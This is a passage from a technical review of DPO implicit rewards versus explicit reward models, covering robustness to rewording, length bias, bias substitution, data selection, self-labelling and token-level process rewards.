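| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| RewardBench, code | 83.0% | 75.4% |

The implicit reward averages 60.2% on the three reworded sets, compared with 66.5% for the explicit reward. On mathematics and code the implicit reward does better, averaging 72.0% to the explicit reward's 62.1%. No result here is close to the 2%. Even on paraphrases the implicit reward stays above chance, presumably because a paraphrase of a long response keeps many of its tokens.

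Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit reward models to changes of wording. The table shows that the implicit reward is less accurate on reworded responses, but the explicit model was already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Its lead was 10.8 points after paraphrasing and 2.9 after translation into French. Translation replaces nearly every word, so if the implicit reward relied mainly on shared tokens, it should have lost more accuracy in French than the explicit model did. It lost 3.0 points, while the explicit model lost 10.7.

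They explain the lead on the original wording by arguing that held-out responses already express familiar content in new words, so the ordinary test is itself a mild change of wording. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the lead shrinks in French. The lead may shrink because translation preserves cues that have little to do with vocabulary, such as numbers, layout and which response is longer.

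Most of the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects comes from RewardBench's mathematics questions. Without them, its average lead falls from 10 points to 4, and the two rewards tie on RewardMATH. When Razin and colleagues trained on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs instead, both rewards scored between 43% and 49% on the UltraFeedback sets. They count this as comparable performance under a change of subject, but neither reward was useful on those sets. The implicit reward kept its lead on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%.

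The same experiment produced the largest gap outside the questionnaire test. On RewardBench's mathematics questions, the explicit model trained on RewardMATH was 98.8% accurate, while the implicit reward was 51.5% accurate. Razin and colleagues classify this as a change of wording because both datasets are about mathematics. But the RewardBench answers are not rewritten versions of the RewardMATH ones, so the two sets could differ in other ways.

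### Other explanations for the gap

Besides its dependence on tokens, an implicit reward differs from an explicit one in that it subtracts a reference model's log-probability and uses the hidden representation at every token instead of only the last. To test whether either difference explains the gap between the two rewards, Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward without a reference model and an explicit reward that averages the representations of all the response tokens. Both behaved much like the standard versions, although this test used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

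They also trained a scorer that asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It reached 71.4% on UltraFeedback and averaged 66.6% on the reworded sets, close to the ordinary explicit model, and was perfect on the questionnaire paraphrases. This shows that using a token's probability as a reward isn't a problem in itself. The problem seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, which change with every rewording, while the "Yes" token stays the same.

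A more popular explanation is that implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy has to learn to produce answers as well as check them, and producing an answer is often harder. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, whereas raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the policy more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin of δ even if the probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of no more than exp(δ / β). With β and δ both at 0.01, the factor is 2.7. A model that used to write a correct proof once in a million attempts could then rank every correct proof above every incorrect one and still succeed fewer than three times in a million.

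The result depends on the margin being small. With the same beta and a margin of 1, the factor is e^100, which is too large to impose a practical limit. A policy with this margin over every possible wrong answer would have to write correct answers almost all the time. The old explanation therefore still partly applies to a reward that must strongly prefer correct answers to all wrong ones, but not to one that only has to rank correct answers higher.

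One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not. After training on 1,000 pairs with Pythia-1B, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward then wrote one answer for each training and test prompt, and none was a correct cycle.

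Random guessing would find a single cycle about once in 181,000 attempts, so the 1,200 answers from each run can't rule out a modest improvement. But they do show that the policy didn't have to learn to find cycles before it could recognise them. This is probably because training only required it to make cycles more likely relative to the rejected orderings in the data, and it could do this by moving probability from those orderings to other wrong answers.

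This result doesn't rule out that the difficulty of generation matters for ordinary text. The test also favored the implicit reward in one way, because every response used the same ten numbers, with no unfamiliar tokens. The result fits the theory about wording, which predicts problems for the implicit reward only when the tokens change. Razin and colleagues add that the difficulty of generation may still explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF write differently, which is separate from how accurately their rewards rank responses.

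### What counts as a shift

Lin and colleagues had found that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones on unfamiliar data, by about 3 points on average. The two studies counted different kinds of data as unfamiliar, so this result does not necessarily contradict the implicit reward's lead on mathematics and code.

| Change from training to test | What stayed the same | More accurate reward |
|---|---|---|
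| Another preference dataset (Lin) | Broad task, such as chat | Explicit in all nine averages |
| Responses from other models (Lin) | Prompts | Explicit |
| News articles instead of Reddit posts (Lin) | Task and annotators | Explicit |
| Paraphrase or translation (Razin) | Prompts, meaning and labels | Explicit |
| Mathematics and code after chat training (Razin) | Little | Implicit, or a tie |

Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears in this table. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained and tested on different sources of chat and summaries, where the test responses do much the same job as the training responses in different words. Both studies find that the explicit model does better on this type of data. Lin and colleagues left reasoning and code to future work. The results on news articles fit less well, because the explicit model also did better when the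 topic changed and the task stayed the same.

The two studies' results on RewardBench still conflict. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and, on the reasoning section (mathematics and code), measured 83.0% accuracy for the explicit reward model and 71.7% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but found the implicit reward more accurate on questions from the same section.

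The amount of training data may be the reason. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, fifty times as many. When they trained on Chatbot Arena, which has 22,000 pairs, their explicit model also scored lower than the implicit reward on reasoning, 62.0% to 73.6%. It scored higher again after training on HH-RLHF, which has 115,000 pairs. In these experiments, the implicit reward did better on reasoning after small training sets and the explicit model after large ones. But the datasets also differ in content, and the two studies used different models, values of beta and numbers of training passes. Training both rewards on increasingly large samples of one dataset would show whether the amount of data explains the difference.

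A larger dataset also helped the implicit reward more than the explicit one on familiar data. On UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 75.2% after training on 2,000 pairs and 77.5% in the larger experiment, while the implicit reward scored 64.6% and 74.8%. The theory predicts this, since an explicit reward can use similarities that the language model has already learned, while an implicit reward needs training on more of the relevant tokens. A developer with a few thousand labels therefore has more reason to train an explicit reward model than a developer with a hundred thousand.

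### Ten small changes to prompts and responses

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, similarly tested 26 published reward models but measured confidence instead of accuracy. They applied ten changes to the chat questions from RM-Bench. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end. The other five rewrite the responses with synonyms, more detail, Markdown formatting, another language, or a combination of translation, detail and formatting.

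For each pair, they converted the reward margin before and after the change into the probability that the preferred response wins. The effect size is the average fall in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To judge whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual falls many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the one observed.

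Most of the 26 models were explicit. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translation did so for 22. For one explicit model built on Llama 3, translation had an effect size of 0.74. Explicit rewards, like implicit ones, can therefore depend on wording. However, the models were generally robust on mathematics and code.

The audit includes two DPO-trained models, and they behaved very differently.

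| Change to the responses | Tulu-2-DPO-13B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| More detail | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Markdown formatting | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Translation | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| Translation, detail and formatting | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The Tulu model is one of only four in the audit that none of the changes to responses or prompts significantly affected. The SOLAR model's confidence fell significantly under all five changes to the responses, and its drops from added detail and formatting were the largest of any model. Two models are too few to show how DPO policies behave as a group, but the difference between them shows that DPO training alone doesn't determine whether these changes affect a model.

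Finding no loss of confidence is also limited evidence that a scorer is accurate, because the audit measures only changes in confidence. A scorer that gave every response 50% would lose no confidence under any perturbation. The results also depend on beta. A large beta turns even small margins into near-certainty, so the same shift in log probabilities can produce a large or a negligible change in confidence.

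The difference between the two models could come partly from how they were scored. When a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, Zang and colleagues use the policy's log probability alone, which falls with every extra token. Such a score would be most affected by changes that lengthen the responses, which are the changes that hurt SOLAR most.

Sensitivity to such changes seems to matter for training. Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on data with similar perturbations. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often GPT-5 preferred the policy trained on perturbed data (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, so it would probably be weaker among ordinary models.

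### Response length

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it depends directly on length. Suppose training has lowered the log probability of a typical token by 0.3, the average that Im and colleagues measured for one DPO model. With a beta of 0.1, a response of 100 tokens then has a reward of −3 and one of 200 tokens has a reward of −6. This margin of 3 gives the shorter response a 95% predicted probability of being preferred, even though the calculation doesn't consider quality. If training had instead raised the typical token's log probability by 0.3, the longer response would have the higher reward by the same margin.

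Whether the formula favours long or short responses depends on whether tokens have gained or lost probability on average, which the DPO loss does not determine. The preference data push it towards long responses, because chosen responses are usually longer and the policy has to give them higher rewards. The general loss of probability that often occurs during DPO training pushes it towards short ones. A length bias measured on one policy may not carry over to another with a different beta or training time.

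Length may also partly explain why implicit rewards seem to vary so much between prompts. Razin and colleagues divided each reward margin by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set. On UltraFeedback, the average was 0.81 for implicit rewards and 1.01 for explicit ones. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the rewards of two responses to the same prompt correlate at about 0.5 for the implicit reward and 0.2 for the explicit one. About half of the variation in the implicit reward would then come from differences between prompts. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so a reward summed over tokens would vary in this way. The constant that the DPO formula omits for each prompt could also produce this variation.

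The simplest correction is to divide by length, as SimPO does. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, this weakened the link between likelihood and length but did not remove it. Dividing by length could also let a policy raise a bad response's average score by padding it. If a 100-token response has log ratios that add up to −30, its average is −0.3. Adding 100 tokens with log ratios of zero raises the average to −0.15 but leaves the total at −30, so the ordinary implicit reward stays the same.

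Another correction builds a length penalty into the training objective. If the RLHF objective subtracts α × length from the true reward, the algebra that led to DPO gives

true reward = implicit reward + α × length + a constant for each prompt

Training then fits the sum of the first two terms to the labels, so the implicit reward is what remains after the length penalty. Suppose α is 0.01, the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, and 73% of raters prefer it. The true margin is 1, the length term accounts for all of it, and the implicit margin is 0. Where raters prefer longer responses, a reward corrected this way will agree with fewer of them, so lower accuracy on their labels may only mean that the correction worked.

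### Removing one bias at a time

Correcting for length can also make a model worse in another respect. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which removing the reward for one superficial feature leads training to favor another feature correlated with it.

They demonstrated it in May 2026 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an explicit reward model from the Skywork series and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

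| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change either one, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

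Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged text as confident. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence. It is less clear that it explains the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

Published corrections can fail less visibly. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. When they pooled responses to all prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger correlation with length than before. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, all five favoured longer answers. A system that picks the best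 of several responses compares answers to a single prompt, so the pooled correlation does not measure how length affects its choices.

They also prove that no statistic from a fixed set of test responses can tell a successful correction from a harmful one. The proof constructs four situations that differ only in the reference model. All scores on the fixed test set are the same in each situation, including comparisons with the true reward. But after training, one policy has improved cleanly, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has become worse because the correction went too far. Measuring quality and several possible biases in the trained policies' own responses distinguishes the four.

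Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all of these measurements. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, including Park and colleagues' 2024 method for correcting length bias in DPO.

The definition of bias substitution covers corrections to implicit rewards, but the training experiment used an explicit reward model, so its figures may not hold for a DPO policy. The correlations that make substitution possible exist in ordinary text with either kind of reward. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore reward flattery as well as confidence, although the rate at which models gave in to users did not change significantly in the training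 experiment.

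## What happens when implicit rewards are put to use

Developers use implicit rewards to choose training pairs, label new responses and score individual steps of an answer. An improvement in the resulting model does not show that the score measures human preference, because a score that is often wrong can still help. Before the first DPO update, every pair has a margin of zero and therefore the same weight, and swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its update. If a share p of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the average first update is 2p − 1 times the update that correct labels would give. That is 40% of the full update when 70% of the labels are correct, and 10% when 55% are correct.

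Systematic errors do more damage because they add up. If a score favours long responses, a model trained on it will tend to write longer ones. Each use also depends on only some of the properties that a measure of preference would have, so a training gain is at most evidence that the score has those properties.

### Choosing training pairs by their margin

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the reward margin to select preference pairs for training. They compute each pair's margin with an existing DPO policy and its reference model, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and train a different model on them. They consider pairs with small margins difficult because the policy barely distinguishes the two responses, so a model has more to learn from them.

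If margins measure strength of preference, the same pairs look like a poor choice, because a margin near zero would mean that raters are almost evenly split and the label carries little information. In *Less is More*, Deng and colleagues had instead kept the pairs with the largest margins.

Qi and colleagues trained explicit reward models on their subsets and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained DPO policies on the subsets and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

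| Dataset | Reward model: smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs | Policy: smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the examples with the smallest margins beat training on a random tenth of the data every time, by 1 to 4 points for reward models and about 1 point for policies. It also beat three other selection methods in all but one case. On Skywork, even the random tenth produced a better policy than the full dataset, so matching the full dataset is not a demanding standard for policies.

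"Difficult" may be the wrong word for the pairs this method selects. Qi and colleagues sort by the signed margin, so the pairs on which the implicit reward most strongly disagrees with the label come first. If the policy used for selection ranks fewer than 90% of the pairs correctly, the selected tenth contains only pairs that it ranks incorrectly. The implicit rewards that Lin and colleagues tested on familiar data were about 77% accurate. Qi and colleagues argue that small margins lead to larger updates, but their argument assumes margins of zero or more. It also applies to the policy that computed the margins, not to the new model, which starts with a margin of zero on every pair.

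A strongly negative margin could mean that the label is wrong, that the comparison is hard, or that the selecting policy has a bias that affects this pair. The RewardBench results suggest a mixture. On Skywork, a reward model trained on the selected pairs scored 77.9% on Chat Hard, compared with 68.9% for one trained on the full dataset, but only 61.4% on reasoning, compared with 83.5%. If the selecting policy favours polished writing, it will contradict the label where the plainer answer is better, and such pairs should help with Chat Hard. Wrong labels could explain the drop in reasoning. Asking new raters to judge the pairs could separate the explanations. They would split evenly if preferences were weak, confirm the labels if the pairs were merely difficult for the policy, and reverse them if the labels were wrong.

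Length explains part of the gain. Selecting the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0% on RewardBench, about a quarter of the way from the score for random selection to the score for selection by margin.

### Labelling a model's own responses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use a policy's implicit reward to label the policy's own responses. In each round of their method, DICE, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Before running DPO again, they usually mix these pairs in equal parts with pairs from the original dataset to limit the effect of labelling errors.

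The method needs the reward to put the best and worst of 16 responses in the right order more often than not, but it doesn't need margins of the right size or rewards that are comparable between prompts. Each round also replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous round, so from the second round on, the reward measures only what the latest round of training changed.

In the first round, the responses with the highest raw implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, chosen so that the average length difference is close to zero. The table shows one round of training with Zephyr-7B on the generated pairs alone.

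| Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 12.7% | 10.7% | – |
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 (chosen value) | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

The raw implicit reward raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.6 points. Almost all the improvement came from the score with its length bias removed, so the experiment is better evidence for that corrected score than for the raw implicit reward.

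With the chosen penalty and half the original data, two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B policy. Part of the gain probably comes from training on fresh responses, regardless of how they are labeled. In a comparison that partly controls for this, Zephyr was prompted to grade its own responses from 0 to 5, and its win rate reached 15.4% after one round, compared with 19.0% for DICE. The labels therefore seem to matter, although a six-point scale may be too coarse to separate responses of similar quality. The policies stopped improving after three rounds.

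Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared labels with GPT-4o's on 500 of the generated pairs. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, an explicit reward model trained on the same data on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs on 65.6%. Lin and colleagues found the reverse, with policies improving more when trained on an explicit reward model's labels. The choice of pairs may have favoured the implicit reward over the explicit models. The pairs came from the DICE training set, so they were the ones on which the length-corrected implicit reward differed most between the two responses, and a scorer is usually more accurate where its margins are large.

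A later method, *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), trains the implicit reward to agree with an explicit one. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them with both an explicit reward and the log ratio of policy to reference, and standardises each set of scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant that the DPO formula omits for each prompt, and the division removes beta. Training then minimises the squared difference between the two standardised scores. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for the reinforcement learning method GRPO. A high correlation between the two rewards after such training would show that the optimisation worked, but it couldn't count as convergent validity, because the implicit reward learned from the scores it would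 be checked against.

### Splitting the reward into tokens

Log probabilities add up over tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

reward(y) = sum over tokens of β × log(π(token) / ref(token))

where each probability is conditional on the text before the token. Anyone can therefore compute a separate reward for every token, even though raters only compared whole responses.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that these token rewards act as advantages. In reinforcement learning, an advantage is how much better an action is than what was expected before it. They treat each token as an action and define a value V for every unfinished text, which is the future reward, less the drift penalty, that the best policy can expect from there. For the best policy,

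β × log(π(token) / ref(token)) = r(token) + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

where r is the token's true reward. When we add this up over a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total true reward minus V(prompt), which drops out of comparisons within a pair.

The same cancellation makes the true token rewards impossible to recover. Take a response of three tokens whose only reward is 1 for the last token. Now assign any number to each unfinished text, and add to each token's reward the number after it minus the number before it:

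| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number assigned to the text after the token (0 at the start) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| New reward | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two rows of rewards imply the same preferences between whole responses and the same best policy, so DPO would produce the same log ratios from either. A given policy and reference model have only one set of log ratios, but we can't determine from any number of response-level labels whether the reward came from the first token or the last.

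There is little direct evidence that token rewards find mistakes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The token rewards changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. They chose this example as an illustration and gave a few more in an appendix. Im and colleagues found that extreme log ratios often fall on full stops and line breaks, which is evidence against the idea that token rewards find mistakes.

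Their theory also implies that searching for likely text under a DPO policy amounts to searching for text with a high reward, including the drift penalty. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised win rates by 10% to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, a 2024 paper, also treats DPO as a token-level scorer. It assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards, and adds that the quality of DPO's training data determines how accurate the token rewards are.

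### Process rewards without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution and normally needs a label for every step. One way to produce these labels automatically is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations from each step takes 80 continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training on whole solutions marked correct or incorrect, with the implicit reward as the score. They then compute each step's reward from its tokens.

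They prove that the sum of the token rewards up to any point equals

β × log(average of exp(reward(y) / β))

where the average runs over the reference model's possible completions of the text so far. With a very large beta, this approaches the ordinary average of the completions' rewards, and with a very small one it approaches the best completion's reward. Suppose correct solutions have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, ignoring the constant for the prompt. With the beta of 0.05 that they used, a step from which half the completions are correct scores 0.97, and a step from which one in a hundred is correct still scores 0.77. Ordinary averages would be 0.5 and 0.01.

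This formula holds for any two language models, just as every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so it can't show that the rewards of complete solutions are right.

To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues had three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, then picked the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

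| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 39.1% |
| Log probability under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic step labels | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, trained on single labelled solutions | 48.4% |
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 50.4% |

The implicit rewards did at least as well as Math-Shepherd, which took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the version trained on single solutions. But log probability from the starting model alone gave about 60% of the gain over a single solution. Dropping the reference model when scoring made no real difference, whereas in Lambert and colleagues' tests on RewardBench it lowered results by up to 18 points. Success here therefore doesn't require the score to be a ratio. It also doesn't require the score to locate the faulty step, because the test checks only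 the final answer. Comparing the lowest-scoring step with the first mistake that a mathematician marks would directly test whether the score locates errors.

In the same experiments, models that scored answers well did not necessarily write good ones. The DPO training that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the best scorer also reduced the share of problems it solved on its own from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO, the only training method that improved the model's own answers, produced the worst scorer.

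*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that uses the token rewards during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and an automatic check marks the final answers. A second language model, which supplies the implicit reward, trains on these marks. The policy is then updated using both the marks and the second model's token rewards. Updating the second model continually is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a fixed scorer's mistakes, and Cui and colleagues found it essential. Compared with reinforcement learning on the marks alone, PRIME performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics and needed 2.5 times fewer samples.

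That is a fair comparison, but the gain doesn't require splitting the reward correctly between tokens. If training adds up rewards without discounting later ones, the best policy depends only on each response's total. A different split with the same total can change how fast training goes without changing the policy it should arrive at. In practice, errors in the split can still do harm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method based on the premise that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps that are scored too high.

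*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over several turns. Its reference model is a recent copy of the policy, so a step's reward measures the policy's change from that copy rather than from a fixed starting point. The name can also mislead, because *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls any process reward learned without step labels "implicit", including several that involve no log ratio.

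### Stability of token rewards during training

If token rewards identify the tokens that matter, they should identify roughly the same ones each time they are computed. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) checked this within a single training run in *Se-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples, saved the policy at 15 evenly spaced points, and computed token rewards for the same 200 samples at each point. They then ranked tokens by the absolute value of their reward. Only 56% of the top tokens early in training were still among the top tokens late in training. If the top group is the highest 20%, as in their plots, chance would give an overlap of 20%.

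The rankings became more similar to the final one as training went on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from early training rather than from the implicit reward itself. But checkpoints near the end of a run resemble the last one partly because little training separates them, and a falling learning rate makes them even more similar. The rankings would also stabilize if the run had settled on the wrong tokens.

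They also found that rewards fluctuated most where the reference model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. The rank correlation between this uncertainty and the variance of the reward over the second half of training was 0.86. Fluctuations at neighbouring tokens were almost unrelated, which helps explain how a response's total reward can be more reliable than the rewards for individual tokens. Suppose each of 100 tokens contributes 0.01 to the reward, with an independent random error of 0.05. The error on each token is five times its contribution, but the total is 1 with an error of only 0.5, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Errors that push every token in the same direction would not shrink relative to the total.

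Se-DPO uses these findings to weight tokens during training. A small network sets each weight from the size of the token's current reward and the reference model's uncertainty. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.2% with DPO to 47.4% with Se-DPO, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Weights frozen early barely improved on DPO, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that weights must keep changing. But they froze the weights about 4% of the way through training, when the policy had hardly moved from the reference model. Weights from a finished DPO run would have been a stronger comparison.

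### Agreement across seeds, betas and reference models

Two checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so their agreement only partly tests reliability. A more direct test would correlate the rewards of policies trained with different random seeds, but nobody seems to have published one. Lin and colleagues used three seeds and Chittepu and colleagues used six, but they report average results, not agreement between the policies.

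There is some indirect evidence that implicit rewards from different models agree. Deng and colleagues found that margins from two sizes of Llama agreed strongly. Qi and colleagues repeated their selection on Skywork with policies and reference models from three families, and reward models trained on the resulting subsets scored 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0%. They infer that the three families rank pairs consistently, but they compared only these final scores, and three quite different subsets could produce similar scores. One of the selectors also compared Gemma's chat model with the version trained only to predict text, so its log ratios included the effects of all the training in between.

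The theory predicts that if training is ideal and the policy can express the true reward, the margins should be the same whichever beta and reference model a developer chooses. This prediction is easy to test. A true margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 between the log ratios when beta is 0.1, and of 20 when beta is 0.05. If training stops early, the policy might reach a difference of 10 but not 20, and its margins would then depend on beta.

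The level of the implicit reward depends on the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is −β × KL(ref, π), which is never positive. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes its own responses resemble them, so the average reward of the chosen responses should fall during DPO. It fell in an experiment on Reddit summaries, but when Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped that first step, the average stayed positive. Two policies that rank responses identically can therefore give them rewards of opposite sign because their reference models differ.
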